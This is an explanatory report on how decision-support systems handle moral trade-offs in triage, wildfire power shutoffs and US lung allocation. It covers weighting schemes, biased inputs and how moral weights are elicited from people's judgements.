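# Designing AI decision support that handles moral trade-offs in high-stakes domains

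## Moral trade-offs and why accurate predictions do not settle them

Decision support software gives a person information for a decision, or ranks or recommends options. Some designs also let the software decide some cases itself. Much of this software does routine work, but some handles choices in which helping one person means leaving another worse off, or protecting one value means compromising another, such as who gets a hospital bed, which town loses electricity, or whether a firefighter enters a burning building. Whoever designs such a system has to decide how to weigh competing claims, even with better data.

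Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) illustrate the limits of guidelines with a hospital that has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it, a fit older patient and an unfit younger one. The guidelines put younger patients before older ones and fitter patients before unfit ones. Each rule is clear, but they favor different patients, so together they don't determine who should get the bed.

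Suppose a perfect forecast gives the older patient an 80% chance of surviving with the bed and then living ten more years, and the younger patient a 60% chance of surviving with it and then living thirty. Both die without it. (These figures are invented.) A doctor who wants to save the most lives picks the older patient, who is more likely to survive. A doctor who wants to save the most years of life picks the younger, whose expected gain is 18 years (0.6 × 30) rather than 8 (0.8 × 10). A third doctor thinks the two have equal claims and tosses a coin. All three accept the forecast, but they still disagree about how to choose. They would also disagree if each patient were certain to live with the bed and certain to die without it. The first doctor would then have no reason to prefer either patient, the second would still pick the younger, and the third would still toss a coin.

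Official rules also differ. A comparison of German and Austrian pandemic guidelines in *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the proceedings of a symposium on the Upper Rhine, found that the German guidelines rule out discrimination by age, social characteristics or disability, but no step of their decision procedure checks for it. The Austrian guidelines instead list four principles: justice, avoiding harm, doing good and the patient's autonomy. *Admission to intensive care* holds that age may justify exclusion only indirectly, as evidence about prognosis. *Frailty Triage* points out that the younger of two equally frail patients has a better chance of survival and a longer life expectancy, which might justify a different decision. A draft national framework in the UK combined age and frailty into one score. If "prognosis" means surviving the illness, age is one piece of evidence among several,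 but if it includes the years a patient has left, age matters nearly as much as it would as a direct criterion.

The bed case is a moral trade-off because every available option gives up something of moral importance. It is also a case of triage, which means deciding who gets treatment or rescue first, or at all, when needs exceed time, staff or equipment. A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems or robots that share such a task and depend on each other's work. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical division of labour, in which the software estimates a patient's survival chances under each level of care, recommends a level and explains why, and the doctor decides. The estimates give the doctor the 80 and the 60, but a recommendation also requires a rule for how to use them.

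### Four kinds of trade-off

The clearest trade-offs are between people, and power companies face them as hospitals do. *Sharing the Load* (Kody, West and Molzahn, 2022) points out that when a company switches off lines to prevent wildfires, many different combinations of lines lower the fire risk by about the same amount, but each combination cuts power to different communities. The fire forecast therefore does little to settle who should lose power.

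Other conflicts are between values, most often between total benefit and equal treatment. *Frailty Triage* holds that it would be wrong to admit a patient with a poor prognosis ahead of one with a better prognosis merely to avoid discriminating. Someone who gives more weight to equal treatment will disagree. But equality alone is no guide either. Kody and colleagues note that a power grid that supplies nobody would count as completely fair.

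Rescue work sets rescuer against victim. A commander who sends firefighters in for an injured person trades a risk to the crew for a chance of saving a life. Soldiers face a version of this. A US colonel who fought in Afghanistan described troops under fire from the roof of a small apartment building that might have had families inside. The troops could destroy the building, go in and aim at the gunmen directly, or withdraw, and each option split the danger differently between soldiers and civilians. The case appears in van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. (Meaningful human control is, roughly, the condition that a system responds to people's moral reasons and that some person understands it and answers for it.)

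Finally, people present now compete with people who will arrive later. Staff can favour later arrivals by keeping a resource free or by taking it from someone already using it. For example, a doctor may send a severely ill but fairly fit patient to an ordinary ward, expecting the patient to survive, and keep the intensive-care bed for someone in worse condition. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that many participants in their triage experiment did this, though the design could not confirm it. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) analyses New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines. Under these guidelines, a medium-priority patient stays on the ventilator unless a high-priority patient needs one, in which case staff remove the first patient's breathing tube and give them palliative care. Many people find taking a machine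 away harder to accept than never having offered it, even where the same number of patients survive.

### Three settings

In the pandemic triage simulation that Van den Bosch and colleagues used, a doctor in an emergency unit decides where to treat 16 patients who arrive at irregular intervals. There are three intensive-care beds and six ward beds, and only home treatment is unlimited. Patients get worse while they wait, and a seriously ill one may die before the doctor decides. Participants mainly lack information about the future, and are told only that between 12 and 20 patients will probably come. For battlefield triage, the military counterpart, the US defence research agency DARPA wants algorithms to which people would willingly delegate difficult decisions. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes how the programme considers human attributes such as risk tolerance,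 rule following and values as well as error rates. This implies that a low error rate is not enough for a medic to decide whether to delegate.

Decisions about power grids under wildfire risk are slower. In 2021, lines belonging to the Californian utility PG&E touched a tree and started the Dixie Fire, the second-largest in the state's history. The only certain way to stop a line from starting a fire is to switch it off, which utilities call a public safety power shutoff. The utility decides whether to do this using weather forecasts up to a week ahead, and warns customers two days in advance, according to *Optimal Load Shedding for Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2023). Switching lines off early loses the utility revenue, but waiting raises the fire risk. Shutoffs also harm customers, including their finances, health and safety, according to Kody and colleagues. Nobody knows in advance which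 line would start a fire, and the next day's demand for power is also uncertain.

Firefighting with a robot is the fastest of the settings. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) describes two simulated fires based on how the Rotterdam Fire Brigade works with its own robot. A person supervises while the robot searches 14 offices. The robot makes some decisions itself and assigns others to the person, who can overrule that allocation. The building will collapse after 150 minutes of game time (15 real minutes). The team does not know at first where the source of the fire is or, in one of the two tasks, how many victims there are. Some decisions carry a risk either way. When the robot finds a mildly injured victim in a burning office, the team can put out the fire first, which risks falling iron blocking the exit, or evacuate the victim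 first, during which the fire could spread.

Van Diggelen and colleagues observe that people who decide before a problem arises have time to think but know less about the circumstances than people who decide on the spot, who may have no time to use what they know. This trade-off exists in all of these settings. A rule about age and fitness, written in a quiet month, is a decision made in advance.

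### Outcomes, duties and the worst off

Outcome-based reasoning means judging an option by its results. In utilitarianism, its best-known form, and in others like it, one lists each option's possible results, weighs each result by its likelihood, adds up the good and the bad for everyone affected, and chooses the option with the highest total. Both of the doctors who calculate in the bed case reason this way, but they disagree about what to add up.

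Duty-based, or deontological, reasoning holds that people have duties to each other, including duties not to do certain things, even when breaking them would produce a better overall outcome. A doctor who reasons this way may refuse to take a ventilator from a patient already being treated, even to give it to one with better chances, because the hospital has taken on an obligation to the first patient. Critics usually object that the second patient then dies because of the doctor's principles, and defenders usually reply that patients could not rely on their doctors if they could lose a ventilator at any time to someone with better chances.

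Another approach to fairness gives priority to the worst off, choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. Suppose two shutoff plans lower the fire risk equally. One cuts 100 megawatt-hours from a single town, and the other cuts 60 from each of two towns. Minimising the total loss favours the first plan, 100 against 120, but priority to the worst off favours the second, because the hardest-hit town loses 60 instead of 100. Kody and colleagues test a method of this kind, which minimises the largest loss at any one point of the network over the wildfire season. The idea is harder to apply in a hospital, because "worst off" might mean the sickest patient, the one with the poorest prospects, or the youngest.

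Guidelines in actual use mix these ways of thinking. Under the Dutch emergency rules behind the simulation, doctors had to stop considering only the individual patient and do good for as many people as possible, a switch from duty to outcomes. But the rules also gave priority to healthcare workers who caught the virus on duty over colleagues who caught it elsewhere. Where they caught it would not matter if the aim were to get staff back to work, so the distinction makes sense only as something society owes to people who took a risk for it.

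### Moral choices inside categories and measurements

People make several moral choices, most of which look technical, before a system shows a recommendation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the ethics of drone swarms that work with human operators, argues that every triage system builds in assumptions about which signs mean urgency, whose condition is easiest to read and which risks are acceptable. Its example is the Aerial Remote Triage System (Álvarez-García et al., 2021), which ranks casualties by major bleeding, walking, consciousness and signs of life. The drone gives spoken instructions to which nobody can reply, so a person who does not understand the language may look much like one who cannot move. The system's colour code also contains an ethical judgement that takes effect before any supervisor acts, because its "violet" category is for cases in which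 it would be unethical to classify someone as dead from a distance.

Measurement also adds bias. Longo cites work by Mösch and colleagues (2023), whose drone-based heart-rate estimates were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall and failed altogether in a third of recordings. Motion, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected the results. Casualties tend to be bloody and dirty, and if readings fail more often on some skin tones, people with the same injury get different chances of rescue. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference, so Longo wants tests to count missed people and reversed priorities too. The size of the effect in a real disaster is unknown because most of these systems are prototypes, often tested with healthy volunteers, simulated injuries and small samples. Longo also warns that visibility to the system could come to determine who is eligible for rescue, which would disadvantage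 people indoors or under debris.

Hospital triage rules can settle moral trade-offs through what they measure and where they set cutoffs. Guidance from NICE, the body that sets clinical standards in England, limited frailty assessment to patients over 65. *Frailty Triage* calls this potentially ageist, because many younger intensive-care patients are also frail and their frailty affects their outcomes too. Leaving their frailty unmeasured was enough to give younger patients an advantage, even if nobody chose to favor them. New York's rules use an organ-failure score to sort patients into low, medium and high priority, so the cutoffs between those classes determine who can lose a ventilator to whom. The state wrote those rules in 2015 and did not calibrate them to COVID-19.

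The advice of a system that copies people's judgement also depends on what its designers asked those people. Van der Waa and colleagues built their advice software from the answers of ten non-experts, who assigned care to each of 16 patients with no limit on beds. In the experiment, however, beds were scarce. The software recommended the most popular level of care, or the next most popular if the first was full, so its advice on who should get the last bed was based on answers from people who had not been asked to ration beds.

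The list of options can hide a trade-off. Utilities typically switch off every line whose local risk exceeds a fixed threshold, according to Kody and colleagues. An operator who follows that rule looks at each line separately, so the threshold determines which towns lose power. The operator never sees an alternative plan that would spare a town that lost power last week.

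## Combining competing values in one score or rule

Suppose three patients, X, Y and Z, need the same treatment and there is enough for only one. Each is scored from 0 to 1 on urgency (how soon the patient will die without treatment) and benefit (how much longer the patient will live with it). X scores 0.9 for urgency and 0.3 for benefit, Y scores 0.5 and 0.8, and Z scores 0.6 and 0.6. Who gets the treatment depends on the rule for combining the scores.

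### Five ways to choose between X, Y and Z

The weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If the weights add up to 1 and w is the weight on urgency, then:

total = w × urgency + (1 − w) × benefit

X's total is 0.3 + 0.6w, Y's is 0.8 − 0.3w, and Z's is 0.6 whatever the weight w. X and Y tie when w is about 0.56, so a committee would treat Y if it set w at 0.5 and X if it set w at 0.6. Few committees could explain why they chose 0.6 rather than 0.5.

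Z never wins, whatever the weights. Where X and Y tie, each has a total of about 0.63, and the winning total is never lower than that. Yet neither X nor Y beats Z on both scores, since Z would gain more than X and is more urgent than Y. On a graph of the two scores, Z lies just below the straight line from X to Y, and a weighted sum can only pick points on the outer edge. With a benefit score above 0.675, Z would win at some weights. Passing Z over can be defended on the grounds that a hospital that met this choice many times, and treated X a quarter of the time and Y the rest, would average 0.6 for urgency and 0.675 for benefit, which is at least as good as Z on both. But this argument is about averages, and may not persuade someone who thinks each decision should serve both values tolerably well.

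Maximin does pick Z. It looks at each option's worst score and chooses the option for which that score is highest:

choose the option with the largest value of min(urgency, benefit)

The lowest scores are 0.3 for X, 0.5 for Y and 0.6 for Z, so maximin across values picks Z. Another version of maximin compares people instead of values, to protect the worst-off person. Maximin across values ignores everything except each patient's lowest score, so a patient with 0.59 for urgency and 1.0 for benefit would lose to Z.

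A strict, or lexicographic, priority order compares options on the most important value, using the next value only to break ties. It selects patient X if urgency comes first and patient Y if benefit does. The smallest difference on the leading value outweighs any difference on the others, so when urgency comes first, a patient who scores 0.89 for urgency and 1.0 for benefit would still lose to X, whose urgency score is higher. Designers often soften this by grouping scores into bands and treating everyone in a band as tied, but then a tiny difference at the edge of a band decides the case.

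Hard limits remove options before any comparison starts. A hospital might refuse to treat anyone whose benefit score is below 0.4, however urgent the case:

maximise the total, subject to benefit ≥ 0.4

The limit excludes X. Between Y and Z, Z has the higher weighted sum once the weight on urgency exceeds two thirds, so adding a limit can lead to an option that would never win on the weights alone. A limit can also apply to an act. For example, a ban on taking a ventilator from a patient who is using it holds no matter how much the next patient would benefit.

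Finding the Pareto set requires no weights. One option dominates another if it scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. The Pareto set contains every option that no other option dominates, so switching between them to improve on one value always means doing worse on another. X, Y and Z all belong to it, but a patient with 0.5 on both scores would not, because Z is better on both. This is a good way to discard bad options, but it doesn't resolve the moral trade-off between those that remain, and fewer options drop out as the designer adds more values.

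Software teams have the same options when they trade accuracy against privacy or fairness. In *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) criticise the habit of letting one dominant value override the others, which is easy but leaves no room for balance. They find weighted ranking more explicit, but doubt that anyone can express a degree of egalitarianism as a precise number.

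### The US lung allocation score

The United States has used a weighted sum to allocate donor lungs since March 2023. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. When a donor's lungs become available, software ranks the medically suitable candidates by this sum, called the Composite Allocation Score, and the top candidate gets the first offer.

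The earlier system was close to a strict priority order. It sorted candidates into 36 groups, mainly by distance, age and blood type, and ranked them by medical need only within each group. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), a briefing for the network's board, describes the result at the edge of a 250-nautical-mile circle. A candidate 249 miles away with the same blood type as the donor ranked ahead of a much sicker candidate 251 miles away whose blood type was compatible but not identical.

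The new score adds up eight components:

score = sum of (weight × rating), where each rating runs from 0 to 100%

HRSA's official guide, updated in May 2026, gives the current weights. They add up to 99.9999 because of rounding.

| Component | Weight in 2023 | Current weight | How a candidate earns the points now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6111 | Fewer expected days earn more, on a steep curve |
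| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6111 | More expected days earn more, on a straight line |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.7222 | All for type O, 45% for B, 6% for A, none for AB |
| Immune sensitisation | 5 | 4.7222 | Steep curve, by share of donors ruled out |
| Height | 5 | 4.7222 | Same curve, by share of donors ruled out |
| Under 18 when registered | 20 | 18.8889 | All or nothing |
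| Earlier living organ donation | 5 | 4.7222 | All or nothing |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 | Shorter distance to the donor hospital earns more |

The curves matter as much as the weights. If d is the number of days a candidate can expect to live during the next year without a transplant, the urgency rating is:

rating = (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

At the current weight, a candidate with 30 expected days gets about 17.9 points, one with 180 days gets 4.0, and one with 300 days gets 0.8. Miller and Alcorn explain the steepness as a matter of equity, because a person who can wait four days loses a quarter of their remaining chance each day, while a person who can wait 100 days loses a hundredth. Points for survival after transplant follow a straight line because each day of life adds equally to the total benefit.

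Applying the same urgency curve to the invented example changes the urgency scores of X, Y and Z from 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 to about 0.71, 0.17 and 0.25. At equal weights, Y used to beat X by 0.65 to 0.60, but now X beats Y by 0.51 to 0.48. Maximin, which used to pick Z, now picks X. The weights did not change, so a public debate about the weights alone would leave out the choice of curve, which also affects the result.

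Published weights also make the exchange rates easy to calculate, so people can dispute them. Having once donated an organ earns as many points as one more year of expected survival after the transplant. A patient under 18 gets slightly more points for age than an adult gets for having only 30 expected days left.

### Where the weights came from

The network's lung committee began with two studies of preferences, one of past practice and one of opinion. In the first, a revealed-preference analysis, researchers estimated which weights in a single score would most closely reproduce the old system's rankings. For adult donors, proximity accounted for 81% of the score, medical priority for 10%, blood type for 5% and age for 4%.

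A weight such as that 81% can't be interpreted without knowing the range of the scale it multiplies. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) explains that the figure comes from comparing a candidate at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which may be farther than surgeons can send a lung. Over realistic distances, proximity still mattered most, but by a much smaller margin.

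To measure opinion, the network used the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty devised to break a complicated judgement into pairwise comparisons. A participant sees two considerations at a time and rates how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely). Six considerations make 15 pairs. The software puts the answers in a grid and calculates the weights that fit them best. If someone rates A as three times as important as B, and B as twice as important as C, then A should be six times as important as C, and the weights are 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. People are rarely this consistent, so the method also measures how much their answers contradict each other.

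In this exercise, 196 people took part in 2020, of whom 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients. They took eight minutes on average. With each group of participants counted equally, priority for children came first with 22%, followed by survival after transplant (19%), urgency and hard-to-match biology (18% each), earlier living donation (11%) and placement efficiency (10%). The groups disagreed, however. Only transplant hospital staff ranked urgency first, and the staff of organ procurement organisations, who recover organs and offer them to hospitals, put earlier living donors first. The general public weighted survival after transplant against urgency at 64 to 36, nearly the reverse of the old formula. Alcorn warned the committee not to read the exercise as an opinion survey, and a self-selected group of 196 could hardly serve as one. (Surveys and interviews on moral preferences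 have problems of their own.)

The committee treated these results as a starting point and then asked how different weights would change the outcomes. In *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) simulated six versions of the score on candidates on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. They varied the weight on placement efficiency (10, 15 or 20%) and made urgency count either the same as survival after transplant or twice as much. In the simulations, 435 candidates died waiting under the old rules, compared with 231 to 280 under the six new versions, a fall of 36 to 47%.

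The network adopted the version with 10% for efficiency and equal weights for urgency and survival. In the simulation, this version led to 260 deaths on the waiting list, compared with 231 when urgency had twice the weight of survival. The adopted version gave more transplants to the people likely to live longest afterwards, but the simulation provided little evidence on whether this justified the 29 additional deaths. It followed recipients for only two years, during which the share who died was nearly the same in both versions (23.4% and 23.7%), and most of the extra years of life would come later.

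### Results since 2023

Early results were good. According to OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent*, transplants rose in the first year from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years on the waiting list, and deaths and removals for being too sick fell 29%, from 24 to 17. RT (2025), a magazine for respiratory therapists, reports on research presented in 2025 which found that 11.2% of candidates died or left the list before 2017, 8.4% after the network widened the search area that year, and 4.1% under the new score, with the sickest candidates gaining the most.

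The results for 2024 are less clear. Valapour, Masotti and colleagues report in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that lung transplants reached a record 3,404 that year, but the death rate among waiting adults, which had fallen to 13.4 per 100 patient-years in 2023, rose to 16.2. They suggest that the rise may be temporary, because the death rate among those who remain on the list can fluctuate for a while when the sickest people leave it quickly. All these comparisons are between periods before and after the score was introduced, and the supply of donor lungs grew considerably over the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement the score produced.

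Some gaps between groups have persisted. In 2024, Black candidates received 250 transplants per 100 patient-years, compared with 366 for White candidates. Over half of lungs now travel 500 miles or more, up from less than 15%.

### Distance and the organs that skip the queue

A ranking only works if people follow it. Organ procurement organisations sometimes allocate organs out of sequence, passing over candidates at the top of the list and offering the organ to someone further down. In October 2025, HRSA reported preliminary analyses of this practice. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, they found a rise that correlates with the introduction of the lung score in 2023. About 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024.

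The score could plausibly lead organisations to allocate more lungs out of sequence. Because it ranks candidates from across the country, the top of each list now includes more hospitals, and each needs time to answer. One member of the lung committee calculated that working through the first 20 candidates could take 11 hours. To avoid that delay, an organisation may prefer to call a hospital that it expects to accept. Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*, found that lungs allocated out of sequence tend to be medically complex and to go to less urgent patients. Organisations might skip candidates out of favouritism or convenience, but they might also do it because these lungs would otherwise go unused.

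Whether the score caused the rise is still disputed. As evidence that it did, HRSA pointed out that compliance fell most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new policy changed allocation most, and not in the West, where it changed little. This regional pattern is better evidence than a national trend. On the other side, committee members noted that compliance had recently improved although the score had not changed, and that nobody had shown why the organisations were skipping candidates.

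The network's board asked the committee to consider giving more points for short distances. In the committee's simulations (OPTN, 2025), a weight of 15% with a revised distance scale shortened the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles and cut the median number of hospitals among the first 25 places from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the margin of error, and children and short candidates received somewhat fewer transplants. Twelve members voted to leave the score unchanged and keep monitoring it. When asked which change they would choose if they had to make one, nine picked this one and three abstained.

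Three days later the board voted 30 to 2 to adopt it as an emergency measure, which lapses after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent following public comment (OPTN, 2025). By May 2026 the official guide included the new weights. The network cut every other component by the same proportion, so the ratio of a child's points to a dying adult's has not changed. But the maximum for a short distance has risen from 40% to 64% of the maximum for urgency.

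The reaction in 2026 was mostly hostile. In February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups objected that the board had overruled its own experts on a problem that had largely resolved itself. Many people who commented in the summer wanted the old weights back, although some organ procurement organisations supported the aim of the change. RT describes a study in *CHEST* that modelled the change for 3,917 candidates. Of those who had ranked in the top ten for a donor, 23.9% no longer did, and candidates with blood type O fell the most in the rankings. The network expects the change to reduce out-of-sequence allocation but not end it.

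### Searching for weights: the kidney policy

Simulation shows a committee what one set of weights would do, but the committee has to guess which sets to try. In multi-objective optimisation, designers instead specify the outcomes they care about, such as deaths, distance travelled and access for children, and software searches for weights that do well on all of them. A standard method is to set a floor for one outcome, find the best achievable level of another, then move the floor and repeat. The results trace out the Pareto set as a curve, which shows how much of one outcome the committee must give up to gain more of another. This method can also find options that no weighted sum would. In the invented example, choosing the most urgent patient among those with a benefit of at least 0.6 selects Z.

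The lung committee used a version of this approach. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied machine learning to simulated allocations to draw such curves. They found that raising the weight for children above 30% would not benefit children further. In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) address the design of a similar score for kidneys. They observe that policymakers' analytical tools had changed little since computer simulation was introduced in 1995.

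Someone must still choose a point on the curve after optimisation, and the result can only be as good as the simulation it relies on. According to Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, HRSA paused work on new scores of this type, including the kidney score, in 2025, mainly because the network was short of money and had more urgent safety problems. Before work resumes, the agency wants a plan for handling lungs allocated out of sequence.

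### When the inputs are wrong for some people

All of these rules take the scores as given. If a score is too high for one group and too low for another, decisions about patients will reflect that error even if the rule is impartial.

The best-known case is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which many American ventilator plans relied on during the pandemic. It rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds the ratings, with a higher total meaning a higher expected risk of death. In 2021, Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues found that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. One reason is creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to judge kidney function. A creatinine level that has been high for years because of chronic kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans, earns the same points as one caused by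 sudden kidney failure. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the error.

Suppose, for example, that a plan gives low priority to anyone with a predicted risk of death above 35%. Two patients both have a predicted risk of 40%, which is correct for the first, but the second belongs to a group whose true risk at that score is 30%. The second patient therefore wrongly gets low priority. If the score is too low for other patients by a similar amount, the errors cancel out and the score looks accurate on average. Changing the weight on survival doesn't fix this, and a larger weight makes it worse. The remedies also have drawbacks. Dropping creatinine from the score loses information about failing kidneys, and correcting the score separately for each group means writing race into a rationing formula.

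The lung score had a similar problem, but in its design rather than in a patient's blood test. Simulations predicted that candidates with blood type O, who can only accept type O organs, would get many more transplants. In the first months they got fewer, 276, down from 308, while total lung transplants rose by 16%. OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* explains that the simulation had left out the screening for incompatible blood types. The board changed the blood-type points in September 2023, about six months after the launch. The transplant rate for type O candidates then improved, but in 2024 it was still the lowest of the four blood types.

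The score's points for height may contain a smaller error. They rise so steeply that a candidate whose size rules out half of all donors gets 9% of them, and one whose size rules out nine tenths gets 63%. In 2024, adults between 150 and 160 centimetres tall received transplants at a lower rate than shorter adults and had the highest death rate of any height group. Valapour, Masotti and colleagues think the score may underestimate how hard it is to find lungs for this group. Recorded data on immune sensitisation account for almost five points of the score, but the researchers consider these data too unreliable for comparing groups, because hospitals enter them mainly to keep as many donors as possible available to their patients.

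### Values that resist a common scale

Some critics object to the common scale itself, even when the numbers are good. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that in hard choices neither option is better, yet the two are not equally good. Suppose a doctor compares a young parent who would gain a few years with a child whose chances are uncertain, and can't say that either has the stronger claim. If the claims were exactly equal, a slight improvement in the child's chances, say by one percentage point, should settle the matter, but often it doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par". A weighted sum can't represent this, because two totals are either equal or one is higher. The lung score is calculated to four decimal places, so even a tiny difference ranks one patient above another.

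One answer is to use a range of weights instead of a single one. If reasonable people would put the weight on urgency anywhere between 0.5 and 0.6, the order of X and Y depends on the weight chosen, and the system could report that the case is hard rather than rank them. If the order stays the same across the whole range, the system can rank them without settling the exact weight. Someone must still decide the hard cases, by judgement or by lot.

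A different kind of resistance arises from what Philip Tetlock and colleagues call a "taboo trade-off", which exchanges something sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. In one experiment, people read about a hospital director who could either pay for a child's transplant or spend the million dollars on other hospital needs. They thought worse of a director who deliberated for a long time before choosing the child than of one who chose the child at once. When the choice was between two children, they respected the director who took longer. The weight on placement efficiency is partly a taboo trade-off. At its launch, half of it stood for the cost of transport, so a sicker patient could lose points because of the cost of flying a lung to them. This may explain part of the anger in 2026, although the critics could also point to the simulated deaths.

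The usual reply is that the lungs go to somebody in any case. Any procedure that ranks patients by more than one consideration trades those considerations against each other, even if nobody writes down the rate. For example, the old lung rules gave distance more influence than anything else, while participants in the weighting exercise put efficiency last. Apparently nobody had decided that distance should matter so much, and it took a statistical study to discover that it did. In *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation*, a paper for the network's ethics committee, Messick (2021) says one advantage of the composite score is that people can see how its parts weigh against each other.

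This is a strong reply to anyone who prefers a vaguer rule, but it doesn't prove that any particular weight is right. It is also weaker against a lottery, which allocates a scarce organ without comparing claims. Visible weights are also easy to change. The committee spent more than two years developing the original score and its weights, but the board raised the weight for distance within five weeks of asking for options.

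### Conditions for a justified trade-off

Medical ethics has a checklist for cases in which one principle must give way to another. It belongs to principlism, an approach that works from a few general principles, usually the same four as in the Austrian pandemic guidelines. As Sanderson and colleagues summarise it, a trade-off has to meet six conditions:

1. There are stronger reasons for the value that wins than for the one that gives way.
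2. Overriding the weaker value has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
3. No morally better alternative is available.
4. The infringement is as small as the purpose allows.
5. The decision-makers keep the harmful effects to a minimum.
6. They treat everyone affected impartially.

The conditions apply to any of the rules above, but they don't replace a moral theory. Sanderson and colleagues point out that one team may defend its priorities by total benefit and another by the effect on the worst off, so two careful teams can resolve the same conflict with different trade-offs. The conditions can still show where a justification is weak.

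The change to the lung score does reasonably well on the fourth and fifth conditions. The board stopped at 15%, above which simulations showed deaths rising, and chose the distance scale that did least harm to children. Whether the change meets the second condition is uncertain, because the link between the score and skipped candidates is only a correlation. It could be challenged on the sixth on behalf of short candidates, most of them women, who already had less access and stood to lose a little more. It seems weakest on the third. The committee had spent over a year on other ways to speed up allocation, and the board had already approved them, but the network had not yet put them into practice when the board voted to change the weights in November 2025.

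## Learning moral weights from people's judgements

For the lung score, people used the analytic hierarchy process to judge how much more one consideration matters than another. In preference elicitation, AI researchers usually ask people a more concrete question, such as which of two patients should get an organ, and software infers the weights from the answers. The method is cheap, and people can take part without knowing what a weight is, but it depends on them having weights to infer.

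### From choices to weights

Designers begin by choosing the features that describe a case. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies on kidney allocation. The first described each invented patient by the decades of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, and past serious crimes. Participants saw two patients side by side and chose who should get the only kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, most with random values. A program then looks for the feature weights that make the whole set of choices most probable.

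The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each patient gets a weighted sum of their features, S, and the chance of choosing patient A over patient B depends on the gap between the two sums:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B))

As an invented example, suppose someone's weights are 0.8 for each decade of life gained and 0.5 for each child. Patient A would gain two decades and has no children, so A's sum is 1.6. Patient B would gain one decade and has one child, so B's sum is 1.3. The gap is 0.3, and the formula gives a 57% chance of choosing A. If B had two children, the gap would be −0.2 and the chance would fall to 45%. For this person, a decade of life counts as much as 1.6 children. Doubling both weights would not change that ratio but would raise the 57% chance to 65%, so the overall size of the weights measures how consistently someone chooses.

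Estimating moral weights accurately requires many answers. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) simulated groups of 20 voters who judged cases with ten features. The fitted models picked the group's true choice among five options 84% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92% of the time with 100. Designers can try to reduce the number of comparisons through active learning, in which software picks the most informative pair to show next. According to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), the technique's effectiveness depends on the designers' assumptions about people's preferences and on how much people's answers vary.

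### What people say when they explain their choices

A survey records which patient someone chose but not why. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) therefore interviewed 20 members of the US public, asking them to imagine being on a hospital committee writing new rules for allocating kidneys. Participants said which patient features should count, then talked through three pairs of patients. Two of the pairs were the same for everyone, and participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

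Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or treated a feature in some other non-linear way. A weighted sum assumes that each additional unit of a feature counts the same, but one participant thought it mattered a great deal whether a patient had children and not at all whether there were one or two. If the first child adds one point for this participant and the second adds none, a linear fit gives each child half a point. It therefore understates the difference between having no children and having one, and adds a difference between having one and having two. Other participants took waiting time seriously only from about five years, after the interviewers told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

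A weighted sum also assumes that the weight on one feature doesn't depend on the others. Two participants cared about a patient's children only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough to have young children. Some participants ignored small differences and decided on whichever important feature was left, which is closer to a strict priority order than to a sum. When the interviewers described several strategies, many participants said weighing features fitted them best, but they could give only relative weights, not precise ones.

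Four people changed their views during the interview. One first said that working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but later used them as a sign of quality of life. Fitting a single model to all of a person's answers assumes that their weights stayed the same throughout. If they changed their mind halfway through, the fitted weights may be a compromise that doesn't match their views before or after the change.

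Six people said they were unsure of their judgements, and some of them wanted more information about the patients. The Bradley-Terry model can represent doubt by putting the chance of choosing A near 50%, but it can't distinguish a person who finds two claims equal from one who is missing a fact. More information would help only the second person. Forcing people to choose hides both situations. Some people would rather toss a coin, and language models are poor substitutes for them. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Gets the Kidney?* that the models rarely express indecision even when a coin flip is available, though training on a few examples often helps.

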